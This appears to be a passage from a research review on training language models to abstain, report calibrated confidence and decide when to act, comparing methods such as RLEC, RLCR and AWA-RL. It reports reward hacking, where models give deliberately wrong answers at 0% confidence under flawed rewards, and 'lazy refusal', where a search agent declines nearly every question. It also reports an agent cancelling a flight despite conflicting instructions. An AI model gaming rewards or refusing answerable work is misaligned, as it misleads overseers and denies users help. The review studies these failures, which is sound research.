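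The clearest failure is on SimpleQA Verified. When forced to answer, the 4B model was right on about 5% of these questions and the 30B model on about 8%, so declining nearly all of them would have scored close to 0, but neither model did so. He et al. suggest that errors there come from missing facts, which leaves less room to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. But when a model can answer so few questions, the decision to decline should be easier. The training data contained math problems and questions with supplied text, but no questions that tested memory for obscure facts, and the models' caution seems to have carried over only partly.

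The researchers tested finer control on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They raised the threshold in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95 and sampled 1,024 replies to each problem at every step. Abstention rose steadily, apart from small fluctuations, and accuracy on answered problems generally met or exceeded the threshold. At the lower thresholds, wrong answers disappeared while the number of right ones barely changed. The trend continued from 0.90 to 0.95, beyond the range used in training. The steps below 0.90 are a weaker test of generalisation because the training thresholds, rounded to two decimal places, covered the same values.

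A further experiment suggests that the model's decisions depend on its ability as well as on the threshold. With a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens instead of 4,000, the 30B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 27% to 39% when it had to answer every question. It also abstained less often on competition math at t = 0.9, as a model should if it has become more likely to be right.

These results are rates over many replies, so they don't show whether the model is consistent on individual questions. Moon's check for non-monotone decisions would show that.

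### A failure that the division can't explain

The diagnosis doesn't apply to the single model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained. Their MATH experiments, like their puzzle experiments, used Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. The advantages therefore reflected the full size of the penalty, yet the model's abstention rate moved by only 8 points.

Unstable training from large penalties, the other problem that RLEC addresses, is a possible cause. The rewards in the MATH experiment match RLEC's with b = 0, and the penalties went up to 10. But RLEC's own b = 0 version trained erratically and still learned to distinguish thresholds, so large penalties alone don't prevent a model from learning to do so.

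The two experiments differ in several other ways. Mohamadi and colleagues had 3,994 training problems and reported results up to step 150, while RLEC used 30,000 questions and, at the reported batch size, nearly 600 steps. Mohamadi and colleagues' model got about 88% of the problems right without penalty training, so most groups of replies would have contained few errors for the penalty to act on. Their prompt gave the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold, whereas RLEC's prompt stated the threshold directly. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Dropping the division appears necessary in RLEC's setting but isn't sufficient in every setting.

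### Training the decision or checking the answer

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, also without the division, and stated a threshold t of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90 in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned 0. These are RLEC's rewards with b = 1, the setting in which He and colleagues found that the model barely distinguished thresholds.

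Four versions of the training differed in how they grouped replies and assigned thresholds. In the control version, the prompts stated varying thresholds but the rewards always used 0.75, so following the stated threshold brought no extra reward. If training had taught the other models to use the stated threshold, they should have responded to it more strongly than the control did.

When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the control answered 2.2 percentage points fewer questions. The closest comparison, a model trained on the same prompts with rewards that matched the stated threshold, showed about the same drop, at 2.0 points.

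Terven and colleagues point to a weakness in the reward. If every reply in a group gives an answer, raising t lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the change. So the model can learn how the threshold should affect its decision only from groups that mix answers and abstentions.

The researchers also trained a separate selector without changing the answering model. The answering model always gives its best answer, and the selector, a fine-tuned copy of that model, estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers recalibrated these estimates on 500 questions with known answers. A program then shows the answer only if the recalibrated probability exceeds the threshold t. The table gives coverage on 200 TriviaQA questions.

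| Method | t = 0.60 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.90 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 78.0% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward follows t | 29.8% | 30.3% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward fixed at 0.75 | 46.3% | 47.5% | 43.7% | 43.0% |
| Selector and external threshold | 45.7% | 33.5% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious overall, but the model still responded to the threshold almost as weakly as before training. The selector's coverage falls as t rises because the program applies the threshold.

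The selector also outperformed a simpler external rule based on the original model's recalibrated P(True). On 2,000 TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector answered an average of 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the rule, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Automatic grading had marked some valid answers as wrong, but the selector kept its advantage after a person reviewed 150 of the replies and the researchers corrected the labels. The researchers had calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA. On questions from NQ-Open, which draws on real search queries, it beat the rule on average but scored slightly below always abstaining.

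The comparison between the two approaches is unfair because each reinforcement learning run used 504 questions, while the selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. The reinforcement learning results also varied widely between the three runs of each version. Matching the reward to the threshold improved the score compared with the control in two runs and lowered it in the third. Terven and colleagues therefore say that their results don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning. For a developer with little computing power, though, the selector was the more reliable choice, and its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

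### New thresholds and new wording

Moon tried to teach the rule by example instead of by reward. Moon started with the released OLMo 3 7B, having already recalibrated its P(True) into a probability of being correct for each of 2,276 trivia questions. In the training examples for t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the model gave its answer if this probability was above the threshold and replied "I don't know" otherwise. In other examples, which had either no rule or an instruction never to abstain, the model always gave an answer.

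The model answered 17% of questions at 0.3, a threshold it had never seen in training, and 31% at 0.5. If it had learned the rule, it would have answered more at 0.3 than at 0.5. Moon then trained another version with examples at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The first data column below shows how many training questions had an estimated probability above the threshold, and the others show how many of 1,000 test questions each version answered.

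| t | Training questions above t | Answered, trained on two thresholds | Answered, trained on four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79% | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 1% | 5% |

Coverage should be somewhat lower on the test questions, because half of them came from the more obscure PopQA. But that can't explain why the version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. Moon suggests that two values gave the model too little to interpolate from, especially since only 3% of the examples at 0.9 contained an answer. Those examples may have taught the model little more than to abstain.

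Training on four thresholds fixed much of this. The share of questions that received non-monotone decisions fell from 14.6% to 0.1%, and the model beat the always-abstain baseline at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. It still failed a test that Moon had set before the run. At an unseen threshold, its decisions should have agreed better with the external rule for that threshold than with the rule for a neighbouring trained one, and they never did. This version also had 50% more training examples than the other and was trained only once, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

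A model that orders its decisions correctly might still be judging how hard a question is for models in general, not its own chance of answering it. To check this, Moon trained a control on decisions based on another model's probabilities. With OLMo 3, the control chose which questions to answer about as well as the model trained on its own probabilities, so there was no sign that the model had learned about its own knowledge. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained on its own probabilities chose slightly better than the control. At a threshold of 0.75, which it had not seen in training, it scored 0.088 per question, compared with −0.054 before training. This was a single run on 500 questions.

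The more serious weakness was sensitivity to wording. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before each question and left the threshold at 0.75, the share of questions that the OLMo 3 model answered rose from 1% to about 93%. The version trained on four thresholds also answered 93%. The original model had gone from 38% to 97%, so the training had added caution that depended on the exact prompt without removing the old sensitivity. When Moon stated the rule as a penalty of 1, 3 or 4 points, the model trained on two thresholds answered 32–42% of the questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

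OLMo 3 learned from a few thousand imitation examples, and RLEC's longer reinforcement learning may produce more robust behaviour. But He and colleagues used the same prompt template in training and testing, so we can't tell from their results whether an RLEC model would stay cautious after a similar change in wording, or whether it could work out the threshold from a stated penalty.

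## Is it better to train the stated confidence and apply the threshold afterwards?

A threshold-conditioned model has to learn a different decision for every threshold. The alternative is to train the model to give an answer with an honest stated confidence c, and have a short program compare c with the threshold t. Training then only has to improve c, which was the weak point when researchers applied external thresholds to models without such training.

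### Scoring a stated confidence

To train confidence, a developer needs a way to score it. Let y be 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule turns c and y into a number, and the rule is proper if a model gets its best average score by reporting its true chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score:

Brier score = (c − y)²

Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 60% confidence scores 0.6² = 0.36, and a wrong answer at 95% scores 0.95² = 0.90. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60%, its average score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it reports 95%, the average rises to 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.36, so overstating its confidence makes its score worse.

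Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the gap between c and y, where lower is better, reporting 60% would give an average of 0.48 and reporting 100% would give 0.40. The model would do best by claiming to be certain.

### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the ordinary 1-or-0 reward. They call the method RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards:

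reward = y − (c − y)²

A right answer at 95% confidence earns almost 1, while a wrong one loses 0.90 at 95% and 0.36 at 60%.

Without the first y in the formula, the reward would be the Brier score alone, and a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Under the full reward, a model that honestly reports a chance q of being right earns q² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right earns more, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

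The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with some relevant paragraphs missing, as in RLEC's training. The model reasoned about the question, answered it, analysed its own uncertainty and stated its confidence as a number. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, and with a second model trained to judge the first model's answers. The last three columns show averages over six datasets the models hadn't trained on.

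| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, new datasets | Calibration error, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1-or-0 reward, second model judges | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

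After ordinary training, the model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, its calibration error was 0.37, and its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. We would expect these figures if it reported 100% confidence every time. RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Much of that improvement came from lowering confidence to the right average level. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy would get about 0.24 by reporting 62% confidence for every answer. The 0.03 difference reflects how well the RLCR model could tell which of its answers were more likely to be correct.

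On math problems, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The separate judge was equally well calibrated and was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. This judge resembles the selector that Terven and colleagues trained and has the same drawback of requiring a second model.

The reward improved calibration much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the ordinarily trained model, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis, and its replies were less than half as long.

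### One reward for every threshold

Training a decision and training a confidence look like different goals, but the rewards are closely related. Take the scoring in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. A program that shows an answer whenever t is at most c scores y − t at those thresholds and 0 at all higher ones. He and colleagues average this score over every threshold from 0 to 1:

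average decision score = ∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = yc − c²/2

Doubling the average reward, yc − c²/2, gives 2yc − c². Since y is either 0 or 1, this equals y − (c − y)², which is RLCR's reward. If an answer given at 60% confidence is wrong, the program shows it at every threshold up to 0.6 and loses 0.18 on average, half the model's loss of 0.36 under RLCR.

RLCR therefore trains a model for the answer-or-abstain game at all thresholds at once. RLCR also has a practical advantage over RLEC, in which a model learns nothing from a group of replies that are all wrong. It gives different rewards to wrong replies with different confidences, so the model can still learn to be less confident.

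Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of scores for threshold decisions. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) credits Schervish (1989) with showing this, and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the Brier score by weighting all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic score by giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. So a developer who picks a scoring rule also picks how much each threshold matters.

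### A small model on very hard math

After Explicit Risk Thresholding failed, Wu, Liu and colleagues stopped stating a threshold and instead averaged the rewards for different thresholds. With equal weights, this gave them the same formula as RLCR. They also tried a version that puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, and another that needs no stated confidence. That last version uses PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The critic's prediction at the end of a reply is used as the confidence.

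They used the same 4B model and math training problems as before, and tested the trained models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results. The average decision score is half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score. The final column is the score a model with the same accuracy would get if it always reported that accuracy as its confidence.

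| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Average decision score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| Stated confidence, equal weights | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Stated confidence, more weight near 0 and 1 | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
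| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The trained 4B model separated its right answers from its wrong ones far better than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 still had twice the decision score because it solved many more problems, but its confidence added almost nothing to the score it would have got by always reporting 68%. The small model scored above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved more problems but was badly overconfident. The larger models date from 2025 and had no special training for the task, so the result shows how much training helps but doesn't show how current leading models would do.

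The researchers tested whether the skill carried over by giving the math-trained model SimpleQA's factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 before training, and they describe calibration as a transferable "meta-skill". The model did get better at ranking its answers by confidence, but the level of its confidence transferred much less well. It got only 5.8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 0.46, so it was still far too confident. Its average decision score works out at −0.14, below the 0 it would get by always abstaining.

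The same approach can attach a confidence to each step of a solution. Wu, Liu and colleagues used only the final answer as feedback to train a version that treats the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution. Measured against GPT-5's judgments of the individual steps, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

### Rewards that a model can game

Small changes to the reward can bring back the shortcut of answering wrongly on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a reward that avoids this. Higher confidence must increase the reward for a right answer and reduce it for a wrong one. Honest confidence must give the highest expected reward. The expected reward for honest confidence must also rise with the chance of being right, so that the model always gains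 by answering as accurately as it can.

Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the last condition. The reward becomes y − 2(c − y)², so a model that honestly reports its chance q of being correct gets an average reward of q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is below 50%. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem averages −0.08 if it tries, but it can get 0 by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the average reward for trying is negative when q is below about 65%.

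Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward on several datasets. The table shows accuracy, so a low figure means the model stopped trying to answer correctly.

| Reward | Safe in theory? | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | yes | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier score only | no | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | no | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
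| Correctness and doubled Brier score | no | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| RLCR | yes | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% |
| c if right, c + ln(1 − c) if wrong | yes | 32% | 29% | 61% | 19% |

RLCR stayed close to ordinary training throughout. The unsafe rewards did the most relative damage on the harder HotpotQA questions, as the theory predicts, and some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the doubled Brier penalty did no visible harm on hard BigMath questions, even though the model was right less than a third of the time. The theory identifies rewards that a model can game, but it doesn't predict when a model will learn to game them.

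A safe reward also doesn't guarantee good accuracy. The reward in the last row meets all the conditions, yet accuracy on hard DeepMath questions fell from 42% to 29%. This may be because the average reward for attempting difficult problems is very small. A model with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average for an honest attempt, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under ordinary training.

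### The Behavioral Alignment Score

The formula in that last row was designed for evaluation. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, call it the Behavioral Alignment Score. It averages the penalty version of the game, in which a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 1 at every threshold up to c, for an average of c. A wrong answer scores

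−∫₀ᶜ t/(1 − t) dt = c + ln(1 − c)

RLCR's reward averages the same payoffs as the Behavioral Alignment Score, but it first multiplies the payoff at each threshold t by 1 − t, which keeps the penalties at strict thresholds small. The Behavioral Alignment Score does not scale them down, so it penalizes wrong answers given with near-certainty much more heavily.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | RLCR reward | Behavioral Alignment Score |
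|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| 95% | −0.90 | −2.05 |
| 99% | −0.98 | −3.62 |
| 99.9% | −1.00 | −5.91 |

This reveals differences that calibration error does not. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy (about 20%) and calibration error (68–69%). Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%. All 12 models in the study scored below 0 on SimpleQA and above 0 on MedQA.

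Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, and keeping the most probable, raised its score to −0.25. Recalibrating its original confidence on questions with known answers raised the score to 0.02. Recalibration removed the overconfidence but did little to help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since a model with the same accuracy would also score about 0.02 by reporting 19% for every answer.

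The score's harshness is also a weakness. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies it to AI agents, notes that one failure at near-certain confidence can dominate the result. A wrong answer at exactly 100% would score minus infinity, so an evaluator has to cap the confidence, and an overconfident model's score then depends on the cap. The maximum loss from an error is 5.9 with a cap of 99.9% and 8.2 with a cap of 99.99%.

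### Comparing the two routes

He et al. trained RLCR on the same data and base models as RLEC, then applied an external threshold to RLCR's stated confidence. The table gives the average decision score over thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

| Questions | 4B, RLCR | 4B, RLEC | 30B, RLCR | 30B, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight benchmarks | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
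| GPQA | 0.069 | −0.016 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience | −0.004 | −0.048 | −0.173 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified | −0.094 | −0.107 | −0.311 | −0.132 |

RLCR did better than RLEC with the 4B model but worse with the 30B model. RLEC's lead at 30B comes mainly from factual questions, where RLCR did much worse than it did with the 4B model. The two methods were close on math and science. With only one training run for each model, we can't tell whether the reversal is due to model size or chance.

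The researchers also compared the 30B models' error rates at equal coverage. RLEC's was slightly lower when they pooled all the questions, and RLCR's was slightly lower when they weighted each benchmark equally. The two models were therefore about equally good at choosing which questions to answer. The gap in score probably came more from where RLCR's confidence fell relative to the thresholds. Recalibrating that confidence might narrow the gap, but He and colleagues used the stated numbers as they were.

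They also found a problem that recalibration can't fix. On AIME, RLCR reported only confidence values such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, although its prompt allowed more decimal places. A program that applies a threshold to these values makes the same decisions at any threshold between 0.81 and 0.89, whereas RLEC's abstention rate changed in much smaller steps. A developer could get finer values by asking for the confidence several times and averaging, as Damani and colleagues did to improve calibration, but this takes extra computation.

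Mohamadi and colleagues compared RLCR with their fixed-penalty Reinforced Hesitation models on MATH. They applied the threshold for each penalty to a single RLCR model, but used a separate Reinforced Hesitation model for each penalty.

| λ | t | RLCR: correct / wrong / abstained | Fixed-penalty model: correct / wrong / abstained | RLCR score | Fixed-penalty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0% | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
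| 1 | 0.5 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3% | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2% | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3% | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7% | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4% | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The fixed-penalty models have a small lead at moderate penalties and a large one at λ = 10. Part of the large lead seems to come from RLCR's coarse confidence values. RLCR's results barely change between thresholds of 0.667 and 0.833, but its coverage drops sharply at 0.909, as it would if many answers had a stated confidence of 0.9. The answers lost between 0.833 and 0.909 were right about 92% of the time, so they were worth giving even at λ = 10. Including them would have raised RLCR's score from 0.17 to 0.23 and closed about a third of the gap.

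Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the rest to what each model has to learn. With perfectly calibrated confidence and the same answers, the two methods would make identical decisions. But RLCR must estimate confidence well across the whole range, while a model trained for λ = 10 only has to recognise whether its chance of being right is above 90.9%. Its training can also change how it answers, because errors are heavily penalised from the start. This is a plausible advantage of training with a fixed penalty.

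### A number to reuse or a decision to follow

Stated confidence is more flexible after training. A cautious user and a relaxed one can apply different thresholds to the same reply, and a developer can recalibrate the number for a new kind of question without retraining the model. A user who sees that an answer came with 60% confidence can also decide to check it. Damani and colleagues found that sampling several answers and weighting each vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. The numbers still need checking on unfamiliar questions, where RLCR's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

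A model trained to decide for itself whether to answer needs no program to apply the threshold, and RLEC shows that such a model can respond to small changes in the prompt. But the user sees only an answer or a refusal, not how close the decision was, and has to ask again to find out what the model would do at another threshold.

Neither route is clearly better on current evidence. For a product with one known, severe penalty, the MATH results favour training the decision directly. When the stakes vary and labelled questions are available, training the stated confidence and applying the threshold afterwards gives a system that is easier to adjust and inspect.

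## Do the findings hold when the decision is to act, search or bet?

An agent, meaning a language model that uses tools such as a search engine or a booking system, can do more than answer or abstain. It can look something up, check a fact, ask the user a question or stop halfway. Each extra step takes time or costs money, and the agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

The threshold rule still applies, but the agent also has to consider what it could learn. Suppose λ = 4 and the agent has a 70% chance of being right. Answering has an expected score of −0.5, so it should abstain if that is the only alternative. Now suppose a search deducts 0.1 points and is equally likely to raise that chance to 95% or lower it to 45%. The agent would answer after a good result, for an expected 0.75 points, and abstain after a bad one. Searching therefore has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.75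 − 0.1 = 0.275 points, which is higher than answering or abstaining immediately. An agent that only compared its current confidence with t would abstain without searching.

The chance of success is also harder to estimate over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* splits the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is fixed" and "the change caused no new bugs". A model estimates the probability of each from the record of the agent's actions, and a program multiplies them. On three sets of agent tasks, this gave better calibrated estimates than asking a model for one overall probability. Multiplying assumes that the claims fail independently, which would be wrong if one misunderstanding affected several of them. The estimate is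 also available only after the agent has finished, so it can help a user decide whether to accept the work but not whether to run the agent in the first place.

### Knowing when not to act

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. In one version the agent should do the job, and in the other, the abstain version, it should refuse or ask for clarification, for instance because the instructions leave out a necessary fact or two records conflict. The agents had tools for looking things up, verifying, and making changes such as deleting a file. When a task called for a change, an agent passed the abstain version only if it did not make the change and said it was holding back.

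A model earned credit for a pair only if it got both versions right, so always acting and always refusing each scored 0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined.

Half the pairs asked for a change and half only for information. Models abstained correctly at similar rates, 58.5% for changes and 61.8% for information, and Liu and colleagues conclude that models aren't more careful when their actions would change something. This resembles the flat curves on exam questions, but it is weaker evidence because the two halves contain different tasks. A better test would use the same task and vary only whether the agent could undo the action.

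Some failures have no equivalent in question answering. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74% of failures where the problem came to light during the task, the model had already seen it in a tool's output but may not have recognised it as a reason to stop.

### Taking on work when failure costs money

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models contracts to write Python code. Working code earned $1 and faulty code lost $1, so a model should have accepted whenever its chance of success was above 50%. Before writing any code, the model gave its estimate of that chance and accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it then learned whether its code worked. All earlier contracts stayed in the conversation.

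Each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts. The researchers built the sequences so that the model could solve half the tasks. Accepting every contract or none therefore earned $0 on average, and perfect choices would have earned $0.50 per contract.

Every model overestimated its chances, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its choices, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began turning down the contracts it was less sure about, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of those offered. This raised its profit because its estimates already contained some useful information, though it did not get any better at telling which tasks it could solve.

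To test whether decisions followed from the stated chances, the researchers looked for a cut-off above which each model accepted. A single cut-off at each level of accumulated profit predicted nearly all the decisions. The cut-off also measures risk aversion. A model that accepts only above 70% acts as if losing a dollar were about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as gaining one is good. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse.

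A high cut-off has other possible explanations. The prompt told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and warned that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. A model that accepted only above 70% might have been following that advice, or sensibly correcting for its own inflated estimates. The models also stated their chances just before deciding, in the same reply, which makes their estimates and decisions more likely to agree. And because the payment never changed, the experiment can't show whether a higher cost of failure would have raised the cut-off.

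In another experiment, ten models tried to fix software bugs with up to 70 tool calls and estimated their chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as a model learned about the task. Models with reasoning switched on did no better. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to decide whether to continue, because its estimate may be least reliable after it has made the most tool calls. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

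### Stopping partway through reasoning

A model can also save effort by abandoning a solution that is going badly. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, give a rule for this. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward. This is the version of the game in which abstaining earns t, so a stopping reward of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4. At each token, let

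V = chance that the final answer will be right, given the text so far

The system stops as soon as V falls below t. If V is exact, this rule never scores worse on average than finishing every solution or abstaining on every question.

The rule can still stop too early, because V is calculated as if the model will always continue to the end. Suppose t = 0.5 and V is now 0.4, and the next few lines will show whether the approach works. With probability 3/8 they raise V to 0.9, and otherwise they lower it to 0.1. The rule stops now and earns 0.5. Waiting for those lines before deciding would earn 3/8 × 0.9 + 5/8 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that waiting can be valuable. They prove that their rule is optimal only for a model that already writes the best possible solutions, and such a model would have little need to abstain.

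The rule also has no separate term for the cost of each further step. A developer can raise the stopping reward to save computation, but an agent that pays for every search should subtract the expected cost of the remaining steps from V. It should ignore what it has already spent, because stopping won't recover that.

To estimate V, the researchers trained a small network on the model's internal activations. They generated many complete solutions with the model, then labelled every position in each solution by whether the final answer was right. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini, using GSM8K and the competition problems in OlympiadBench.

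The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench when each system answered only a tenth of the problems. The alternatives decided either before the solution began or at one fixed point early in it.

| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Stopping at any point | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 75% |

With these accuracies, Phi-3-mini would beat the always-abstain baseline only when the penalty for an error is below about 1.8, and Qwen only when it is below about 10. The new method saves somewhat less computation than deciding at the start because it has to read part of each solution. The main comparison doesn't include a check on the finished solution, so it's unclear how much accuracy a system loses by stopping early.

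As with other rules applied from outside the model, these results are evidence that the model's activations contain a usable estimate of q, but not that the model would stop by itself. The researchers set the threshold to produce a chosen abstention rate. Setting it from a stated penalty instead would require V to be well calibrated.

### Training search agents to decline

Search agents have an extra reason to give up too soon. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with up to 20 turns of searching. When the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, it almost never declined and learned to get 49% of the questions right. When the researchers added a reward of just 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of them.

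Zhang and colleagues call this "lazy refusal". A correct answer may need a long series of good searches, while a refusal takes one short reply, so the model receives the reward for refusing much sooner. GRPO probably makes this worse because, as in the abstention trap, when a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, it reinforces refusing just as strongly however small the reward for refusing is.

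Their method, AWA-RL, bases the reward for declining on how well the model can already answer each question. Before this training, the researchers measure p, the share of attempts at a question that a version trained without abstention gets right, and treat anything below 0.05 as 0.05. A correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and

base reward for declining = 1 − p^γ

The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, declining a question that the model gets right 60% of the time earns 0.4, and declining one it gets right 20% of the time earns 0.8. At γ = 0.2, those rewards fall to 0.10 and 0.28. If the model's chance of success stays at p, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when p is above 50% at γ = 1, and above about 25% at γ = 0.2. These thresholds correspond to penalties of 1 and about a third for a wrong answer.

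During training, the method also lowers the reward if the model declines more questions than its past success would predict, down to −1 if it declines everything, and raises the reward if it declines too few. This prevented the collapse. A model trained with γ = 0.2, and with no earlier training in searching, declined 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right.

Results were better when the model first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table shows results for this case, averaged over three sets of questions. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

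| Reward for declining | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 0.12 | −1.19 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 0.22 | −0.60 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 0.25 | −0.59 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 0.30 | −0.18 |

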